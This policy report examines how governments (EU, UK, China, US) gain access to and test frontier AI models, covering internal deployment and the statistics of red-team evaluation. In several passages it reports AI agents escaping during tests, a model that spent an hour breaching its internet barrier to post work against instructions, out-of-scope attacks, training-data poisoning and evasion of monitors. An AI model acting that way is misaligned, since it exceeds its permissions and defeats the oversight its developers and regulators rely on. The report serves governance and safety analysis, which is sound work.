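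OpenAI, by contrast, approached the Commission and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier welcomed the offer and hoped Anthropic would make a similar one, but the Commission had not decided who would use the model. The candidates were the EU's cybersecurity agency, the Commission's digital department, and the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Regnier gave no details of how they would keep the model secure. A company whose model can break into networks would reasonably want to know who will use it and how they will secure it before handing it over. Britain's institute already had a testing team and procedures, and according to The Decoder it was the only European authority that had tested Mythos Preview.

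The AI Office also has a disadvantage that better security would not remove. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* pointed out that developers hesitate to give it access because it is a regulator. If UK AISI finds a fault, it can suggest a repair, whereas the AI Office might fine the developer for the same fault.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, a move RUSI saw partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. Ten days later, the American export directive cut European customers off from the newer Fable 5, and nothing in European law could have restored their access.

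### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Four articles of the AI Act contain the main ones:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
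| 93 | Require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the text of Article 92 of the AI Act, which requires the AI Office to consult a board of member states before evaluating a model. The AI Office can then test the model if the developer's documents leave questions open, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel could prompt such an investigation. The AI Office can therefore test a model for systemic risk even if the developer has answered its questions adequately.

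The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows testers to request access to a model's source code, weights and host servers, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while they use it. Their access may match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. Formally, this is the white-box access that outside evaluators of closed models still lacked in January 2026.

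The regulation also addresses some ways a company could obstruct a test without refusing it. The Commission can specify how fast the connection must be and how many requests it must handle, so a developer cannot offer access that is too slow to use. It can also make the company turn off logging that would record the test. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission considers any contracts the expert had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude many of the best-qualified people, because evaluators usually gain experience of unreleased models by working for the companies that build them.

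The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing access alone. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for developers with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, a far greater deterrent than the $1 million penalties in American state laws. The Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

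### How early the powers apply

The Act mainly regulates models that a developer has placed on the European market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that. The Commission will therefore usually evaluate a model only after its release. It may learn of the model earlier, because developers must notify it once they expect to pass the training-compute threshold, but the notification does not give it access to the model for testing.

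The exemption may not be complete. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from release and use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer could reply that the duties in Article 55 don't apply until a model is on the market. No court has decided the question.

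In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The urgency must come from a risk of serious damage, and there must be initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. If a developer had done every required assessment and disclosed that its model could disable power stations, officials would still need to show that its precautions fell short of the Act before they could block the model. They would also need to learn of the danger before release, but their power to test may not start until afterwards.

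The Act covers some models that the American scheme leaves out. Arab48 noted that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can demand information about such a model, but a recall would achieve little once thousands of people had copied the weights. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

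### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending developers requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but developers can be fined for ignoring such a request or answering it misleadingly, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

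According to Mondaq, the Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, independent testing before release and monitoring afterwards. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and these requests also concerned copyright. Arab48 reported that the recipients included Chinese companies, but the Commission did not name them.

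By then the Commission already knew about the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies had told it privately before they went public, Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The inquiry into those attacks then moved slowly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 31 July | OpenAI and Anthropic brief the Commission on the attacks |
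| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests to developers |
| By 9 October | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks |
| 6 November | It sends both companies more specific questions |
| 24 November | It receives their replies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are planned |

In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) gives Virkkunen's reasons for asking. She said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added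 that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

That last remark identifies a limit on any power to demand information, because even the threat of a fine cannot make a company hand over records of an attack that nobody noticed. The Commission could order an evaluation to see how a model behaves, but none had been announced by early December.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said proceedings could start in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The companies are likely to invoke the exemption for research because their agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. According to Uuk, a group of civil-society organisations,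 researchers and members of the European Parliament has urged EU leaders to take every available step, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

The AI Office is still adding staff. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reported that the office gained 38 people before enforcement began. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The 38 new staff also have to handle copyright, documentation and complaints about companies of every size, so only some of them can work on dangerous capabilities.

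### Britain's access and the White House

No British law gives UK AISI a right to access models. It relies on agreements with developers, which a third party could interrupt. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

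A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with events in June, when British and American testers both worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. Business Standard described the request as a change of policy.

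Anthropic appears to have complied. City AM's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the company had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to bring in more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He stressed that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

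The American request did not need legal force to work, because Anthropic had more to lose by displeasing the US government than the British one. The Commerce Department had recently taken two of Anthropic's models off the market with a letter, while UK AISI had no power to require access.

Even a short wait for the Americans would leave British testers less time. In the Kestrel example, British testers who started with the NSA on 30 January would have 61 days before public release. If they had to wait until the NSA finished on 1 March, they would have 31 days, or none if the company skipped the partner stage.

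The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to the Telegraph. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the story on 12 October, when neither company nor Trump's representatives had commented. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credited the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Telegraph's report is consistent with the institute's later tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, just before OpenAI released it.

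A British law requiring access could stop a developer from refusing for commercial reasons, but an American company under an export order would have to break American law, break British law or stop serving Britain. The same conflict could arise with the Commission, because its testers are also foreign nationals.

### China's assessment before a service opens

Chinese law requires checks on some generative AI services before the public can use them. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the rule covers any general chatbot for the Chinese public.

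The company does most of the testing itself or hires a firm to do it. It sends the regulator's provincial office a report on its training data, blocked keywords and test results. Officials can put their own questions to the model before the file goes to the national regulator. Models used only inside a company and services offered only abroad do not need this approval.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements in February 2024, and a national standard with much the same content followed in 2025. They list 31 risks under five headings:

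- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as the theft of trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy
- answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine

The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

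A 95% pass mark may be acceptable for offensive content, but it is poor protection against a determined attacker. If a model answers 5% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Refusals are also a poor measure of capability. The 2024 document tells companies to watch for models that could help write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but sets no test for this. Z.ai could therefore have met the published requirements without measuring how well GLM-5.2 breaks into computer systems. Chinese security agencies may run such tests in secret, but the filing system provides no evidence that they do.

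The system still shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before they launch. China could add a test of cyber or biological capabilities to this procedure, which companies already follow, more easily than it could create a new one. The test would cover some of the strongest open-weight developers, whose models American and British officials now usually see only after release.

### Late powers and early access

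| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | AI Act | Agreements with developers | Interim Measures of 2023 |
| Usual timing | After release | Before and after release | Before a public service opens |
| Deepest access | Same as employees', or more | Whatever the developer agrees to | Company's report and officials' own questions |
| Main subject | Compliance and systemic risk | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Content and training data |
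| If the company refuses | Fine or restriction | No penalty | The service cannot open |

Europe loses warning time by starting late. Warning time is W = L + h − e, where L is the lag, h is the head start and e is the testing time, including any wait for access. With UK AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, British testers who receive a model a month before release and need a month to test it have 4 to 7 months of warning. If the Commission demands the same model on release day, waits a month for access and then needs a month to test it, h is 0 and e is 2, so it has 2 to 5 months of warning.

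If the developer refuses to cooperate, British testers have only the public product with its safeguards on, or nothing if the model is not on sale. The Commission can still demand a version that shows what the model can do, provided the developer has put the model on the European market. Mythos Preview, which only selected partners received, might have been out of reach for both the British testers and the Commission.

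The Commission can also act on what it finds, while UK AISI has to persuade the developer to act. But taking a model off the European market would not protect a Spanish hospital from a criminal who uses it in another country, and it might deprive the hospital's own security staff of a useful tool. Two extra months of warning would often help Europe more against cyberattacks than the power to ban a model.

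A country could try to separate testing from enforcement. The law would require developers to give an independent institute their models before release, but would bar the regulator from using the institute's findings as evidence for a fine except in serious cases. Developers would have less reason to hide things from the testers, although they would have to trust officials to keep the two roles separate.

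### Joint tests and shared results

Governments could also share results instead of each testing every model. If three governments each needed 20 working days, a developer would have to accommodate testers for 60 days if they took turns, but only about 20 if they tested together. They could also compare their scores. A difference might reveal that one team had used better prompts, which nobody would notice from a single score. UK AISI and CAISI have worked this way, most recently on the Chinese model Kimi K3.

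In spring 2026, the Commission needed to know Mythos Preview's capabilities more urgently than it needed access to the model, so shared British test results could have helped. UK AISI published an evaluation, and a private briefing might have added details about particular weaknesses, but the institute had promised companies confidentiality. Developers might share less with British testers if they expected the findings to reach a European regulator that could fine them. The institute and the Commission could agree to share conclusions about a model's capabilities, which defenders need, and withhold evidence about a company's conduct.

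Results are also hard to compare without a shared definition of adequate access. RUSI noted that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. A shared report should therefore list the model version, its safeguards, the tools and the number of attempts, even if it withholds the test questions.

Political disagreement has further limited cooperation. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to make the subject the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, LBC reported. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. The EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

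Governments would need to agree on much less to exchange test results than to adopt common rules. Two governments can share a warning about a model even if one wants to license it and the other does not want to regulate its developer. The White House's request in September hindered such exchanges, because making an ally's testers wait also delays any results they could send back.

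## Models used only inside the companies that build them

Governments can share test results only for models they know about. Most current rules in America and Europe, including Executive Order 14409, apply around the time a model is released. But a company's most capable model is usually not yet released, and some models are never released.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, traced the problem to product law, which assumes that a company develops something, then sells it, and that harm comes from customers using it. But an AI model can do useful work, or damage, as soon as employees connect it to the company's computers. Internal use also produces none of the evidence that follows a release, when customers complain, researchers run tests and journalists write about the results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced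 in September 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors on site who can see monitoring data in real time.

The version that employees use can also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Companies often use helpful-only versions, which lack the usual safeguards, for research, and may let them change experimental code or start training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes defining the models to report by the work they do, such as AI research or running safety tests, even if a version is also on sale. A rule that covered only unreleased models would miss a public model used inside the company without its safeguards.

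### How far internal models run ahead

In early 2026 the models inside the top companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to *Under the Radar* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The institute does not explain how it arrived at that figure. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar estimate in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, guessing that a job at a frontier developer is worth as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But his estimate covered all kinds of safety-relevant information, and he thought that employees' lead on capabilities alone had become small. The two-month figure is therefore best treated as an informed guess.

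Individual models give a wider range, partly because each interval starts and ends at a different point:

| Model | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of initial training to release | About 7 months |
| OpenAI o1 | Earliest known existence to release | 10 months |
| OpenAI o3 | Announcement to release | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use to announcement | 6 weeks |

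OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. The gap shows how long a company can take to prepare a product, but the public already knew about the model, and an official could have asked to see it the day after the announcement. The six weeks for Mythos Preview ran from 24 February 2026, the date given in *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures blog, to 7 April. During that time, the public had no official account of the model.

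A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index at about 161, against 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months. These are rough readings from a graph, and Anthropic used some internal benchmarks, so the scores cannot be compared directly with public ones. Still, eight points is Epoch AI's average gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models. If the readings are right, employees with access to Mythos Preview in March had about the same lead over the public as the public had over users of open-weight models.

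Some developers have no public model to compare with their internal ones. The America First Policy Institute pointed out that the American government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model. SB 53 may not help, because only "large" developers have to report on internal use. A company without a product would probably fall below the $500 million revenue threshold for that category. Anthropic's June policy framework would avoid this problem, because it also covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

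A developer that has released no model may not have a dangerous one. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round and had released no public model by October 2026, but the forecasting company FutureSearch thought it unlikely to build a broadly defined frontier model soon. Officials outside a company cannot easily tell whether it has failed to build a capable model or has built one and kept it private.

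Buck expected the gap to shrink at first, because competition pushes companies to release quickly, and then to grow if one company pulled far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the researchers interviewed clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One participant suggested that a company could keep its best model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it.

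### Theft, misuse and a model that would not stop

A thief who wants the most advanced models has to steal them before release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives examples of weak security at that stage. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A foreign agency with a stolen internal model could attack American systems with better tools than the defenders have. The theft is also hard to undo. *The Closing Window* explains that a company that deletes a dangerous model cannot prove to anyone else that every copy is gone.

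An intruder could also alter the model without stealing it. Researchers found in 2023 that as few as 100 poisoned examples in a training dataset could manipulate a model's output. If the company then uses that model to help train its successor, the fault may carry over.

Employees do not need to break in to get access to these models. The America First Policy Institute worries most about employees who are foreign nationals. It noted that the export order of June 2026 named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although some reports said a successor to Mythos finished training late that month. Nationality is a crude test of risk, since an American employee with a grudge or a debt has the same access. It is more useful to ask how many people can use a version without safeguards and whether anyone checks what they do with it.

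The model may also cause trouble without anybody asking it to. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes such a case. The company had given some employees a model trained to work on one task for a long time. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. IT Brief UK described a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The model found an improvement and had instructions to report it only in Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Under the contest's rules, entrants were supposed to submit their results on the public site GitHub. The model followed those rules, spent about an hour finding a weakness in the barrier between it and the internet, and posted its work.

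Posting a training method did little harm, but OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed the behaviour. OpenAI paused internal use, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unauthorised actions and began monitoring whole tasks instead of single steps, then restored limited access. This happened before any release, so a government that tested only finished products would have seen the repaired model and might never have learned of the fault. Outsiders know of the episode because OpenAI chose to publish it, and they have to rely on OpenAI's own account that the repairs worked.

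Companies can test a model before their own staff start using it. Anthropic, for example, assessed Mythos Preview's behaviour before deploying it internally and included the assessment in the model's documentation. Governments have so far concentrated on testing models before public release.

### AI research done by AI

Companies increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones. If a company keeps its best model for AI research to itself, its internal models can improve faster than its rivals' models, and a two-month lead comes to represent more progress. *The Closing Window* adds that such a model could drive progress just by running, without another large training run. Regulators would not detect this progress under a law that tracks large training runs.

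Most of the evidence on how far this has gone comes from the developers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. In June the company had reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its new code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that, as a result, people at Anthropic could not review the code as fast as Claude produced it.

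That bottleneck is one reason why figures on code say little about the speed of research. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest as it was, the whole job speeds up by

**1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)**

If coding is half of the work (s = 0.5) and AI makes it four times as fast (k = 4), research goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research, since the other half of the work would take as long as before.

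The estimates of k also vary widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated the speed-up from AI at a factor of 4 on average. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from a group of forecasters, compared this with a METR study that found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, and with a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Employees may overestimate the speed-up, because people who use a tool all day are poor judges of how long the work would have taken without it.

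A company may also want to show investors fast progress and regulators slow progress, and it can define "lead" or "research" to suit each audience. A government needs the same measure from every company, ideally checked by somebody else. OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), accepts much of this. It acknowledges that tests triggered by a release may not give governments enough information, and asks for regular outside assessments of internal models and of progress in AI research done by AI. CAISI would develop the measures, certify the assessors and receive their findings.

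### What a government would learn, and when

The America First Policy Institute's first choice is for the government to get access to a model as soon as it outperforms the company's previous best, whatever its stage of development. Officials could add this to the voluntary scheme under the executive order, or the president could try to make it compulsory. A developer can already ask whether an unfinished model is covered, but unless the unpublished framework settles the matter, it is unclear whether the developer would then hand the model over. Early access would let the government test for abilities the company had missed and use the model to find flaws in government networks.

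The institute's cheaper option is a monthly report to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and CAISI. It would contain benchmark scores, the computing power devoted to internal models, and known weaknesses in the models and the company's systems. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues proposed reporting scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. They would also ask companies how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the model deceive its monitors. An official would learn more about the danger of internal use from these answers than from another benchmark score. Sensitive details would go only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

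California already receives something in writing. Under SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every quarter of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's act contains a similar duty. Kwon and Casper found several weaknesses in these rules:

- the state gets the company's conclusions without the test data behind them
- nobody independent verifies the summary
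- the acts do not specify which changes to a model require an update between summaries
- some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a word the acts leave undefined

A company could therefore report in good faith on 1 April and be using a much more capable model by the end of the month.

An outside evaluator working inside the company could see that change as it happened. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and OpenAI followed in November with its agreement with METR and three other firms. In one published example from before Anthropic's pledge, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in March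 2026 and, in May, a review of what Anthropic had written about the risks of automated research. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

These evaluators learn more than a government would from any report, but they have no duty to tell officials what they find unless a contract or a law requires it. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability might be allowed to tell only the company. If evaluators are to warn the government, a clause that lets them contact it and sets a deadline for doing so matters as much as how much access they have.

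The warning-time formula, W = L + h − e, shows how much each remedy could add. L is again UK AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag between a release and an open-weight equivalent. If the government gets a model when employees do, two months before release, and tests it for a month, the warning is 5 to 8 months (4 + 2 − 1 to 7 + 2 − 1). For reports, e is the wait until the next one is due, and the table uses the longest possible wait.

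| What the government receives | Wait or testing time | Warning if internal use lasts 2 months | Warning if it lasts 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, a month before release | 1 month | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |
| The model, as soon as employees have it | 1 month | 5 to 8 | 7 to 10 |
| Monthly report | Up to 1 month | At least 5 to 8 | At least 7 to 10 |
| Quarterly summary | Up to 3 months | At least 3 to 6 | At least 5 to 8 |
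| Immediate notice from an evaluator in the company | None | 6 to 9 | 8 to 11 |

If the company has found the dangerous ability and describes it honestly, a monthly report gives at least as much warning as access with a month of testing, and costs much less. The quarterly summary can arrive a month after a model's release, when it adds nothing because SB 53's public transparency report is already out. The state would do better to require a summary whenever a much stronger model goes into internal use.

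The figures apply only if nobody steals the model during internal use. The formula also requires a release date, so it doesn't cover a model that its developer never releases. Officials without access to such a model may learn of the ability only when somebody else reproduces it.

### Moving targets, triggers and leaks

A test of an internal model may describe a version that nobody uses any more, because staff keep training these models, connecting them to new tools and running several versions side by side. Demanding tests of long tasks are also expensive and hard to run reliably. If five companies each produced a slightly better version every week and each review took 30 days, the government would have about 21 reviews in progress at any time (5 × 30/7).

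It could instead ask only for large improvements. With UK AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks a model can handle grows by a quarter in

4.7 × log₂ 1.25 ≈ 1.5 months

With that trigger, each company would submit a model about every 46 days, and the number of reviews in progress would fall to 5 × 30/46, or about three. But an improvement of just under a quarter would go unreported for some weeks.

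Companies could evade any such trigger. A company could split the work between two specialised models that each score below its previous best, or delay running the benchmark until it was ready to share the result. The America First Policy Institute wants to use the executive order's classified benchmark, which developers would find harder to train for. But a company without the questions cannot know when its model has passed, so the NSA would need regular access to the company's models to check. A public benchmark could serve as a first signal, and the classified one could then determine whether the model had passed. Evaluators inside the company could check whether staff had run the public benchmark on time.

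Greater access also means that more people know about a model and might leak it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warned that a report could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, and that news of a large shift of computing power to internal research could lead rivals to do the same. A description of the monitoring systems might also help a misaligned model evade them. High-level summaries avoid most of these risks. Live access is harder to protect, which is another reason to test on the company's own servers.

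*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a different objection, which concerns the reviews governments already run. If officials delay a release while employees keep using the model, the gap between internal and public models widens, giving more power to the few people with access to the better one. The post argues that society learns from public use, and that the time to intervene is before a model starts doing AI research. It favored releasing Mythos Preview soon after training. That seems to take the risk of cyberattacks too lightly, given what UK AISI later found the model could do, and the post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. But its warning about the gap still applies to any review that holds back public release without restricting internal use. Testing the model while employees are first trying it avoids widening the gap.

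## What a regulator can and cannot verify

However early officials get access to a model, they cannot settle some of the developer's claims just by trying it out. The developer of Kestrel, the invented model from the account of the American scheme, might tell the NSA that Kestrel cannot break into a power station, that the agency has seen everything the model can do, and that it behaves the same way for customers as it did in the tests. The developer might also say that customers will get the version the NSA tested, and that it has no stronger model. One good counterexample would disprove any of these claims, but confirming them takes far more work, and nobody can yet confirm some of them.

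### "The model cannot do this"

Suppose the NSA tests whether a model called Kestrel can carry out an attack, and Kestrel fails all ten attempts. A model that succeeds one time in five would also fail all ten attempts in about 11% of tests (0.8^10), so the NSA cannot conclude that Kestrel is incapable of the attack. It can only calculate an upper limit on Kestrel's likely success rate.

The formula for missing a rare answer, (1 − p)^n, applies here too, with p as the success rate and n as the number of independent attempts. The tester looks for the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

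(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives **p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If every red-team attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26% after 10 attempts and 9.5% after 30. For n attempts, it is approximately 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for weighing evidence about AI systems, gives the number of failed attempts needed to lower the bound to 1% and 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the number for 0.01%.

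| Failures without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |

Rare events are the main difficulty. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, a test with 100 attempts has a 99% chance of missing it (0.9999^100), but a million uses will produce it about 100 times.

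OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model still attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 2 of 500 simulated runs after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access. With only 100 runs, the institute would have had about a 67% chance of seeing no such attacks. In OpenAI's own simulation of internal coding work, an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%. A test with 100 runs would miss something that rare 94% of the time. Governments usually lack the recorded work needed to measure such rates, which is a good reason to ask developers, who have it, for their figures.

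The formula also assumes that each attempt is a fresh one. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by

**1 + (m − 1)ρ**

where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ measures how alike the model's responses are within a group. With groups of 25 and ρ = 0.1, 1,000 prompts are worth about 1,000/3.4 = 294, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. The correction is approximate, but it always weakens a clean result.

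If a developer reports only a percentage, officials cannot tell what it means. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared how developers report results of zero or nearly zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed between 5 and 30, depending on the task's complexity. All of these results can appear as 0%, so officials also need the number of attempts and the rounding rule.

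### What a clean result is worth

Upper bounds show what officials cannot rule out, but officials also need to know how much a clean result should change their minds. Kaur, who works in the research arm of the security company APIsec, compares the possibility that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate with the possibility that it does so at half that rate. Suppose an official considers these equally likely, and the model then gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the number in a widely used benchmark.

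| Higher of the two possible rates | Official's belief in the higher rate before the test | After 520 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 49% |

Regulators can learn a lot about common failures from an ordinary benchmark, and these include much of the bad behaviour they care about. The benchmark is almost useless for rare failures. It would have to be hundreds of times larger to detect failures that are rare but catastrophic.

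Kaur also calculates that, if releasing an unsafe model were 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, an official would need 915 prompts for a rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. An official may be able to afford even 92,097 short questions, but not that many long tasks. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on UK AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so 92,097 runs would cost about $15.5 million, more than CAISI's annual budget.

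Using better testers is usually cheaper than running more tests. Suppose an official thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If a team that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones fails to break it, the official should lower that estimate to 10%. If the team instead breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure should lower the estimate only to 40%. Each team's whole effort counts as one trial, even if an expert types a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to the previous ones.

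A regulator should ask how often the same testers succeed against a reference model that is known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur found that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the testers' success rate against them.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that a model's safeguards hold. UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, which reflects badly on the safeguards but also shows that its testers are skilled. If they spent as long on a new system and found no way through, that would be much stronger evidence that its safeguards hold than a clean score on a fixed list of prompts, though it would not rule out an attack that nobody has invented yet.

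### Tasks with several steps

A dangerous task often has several steps, and a model may almost never complete all of them in a test. Evaluators therefore test each step separately, starting the model at the beginning of that step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) showed that the meaning of the results depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails.

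Suppose a task has four steps and a model has a 5% chance of success each time it attempts a step. If every failure sends the model back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about 0.06%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing is 74%.

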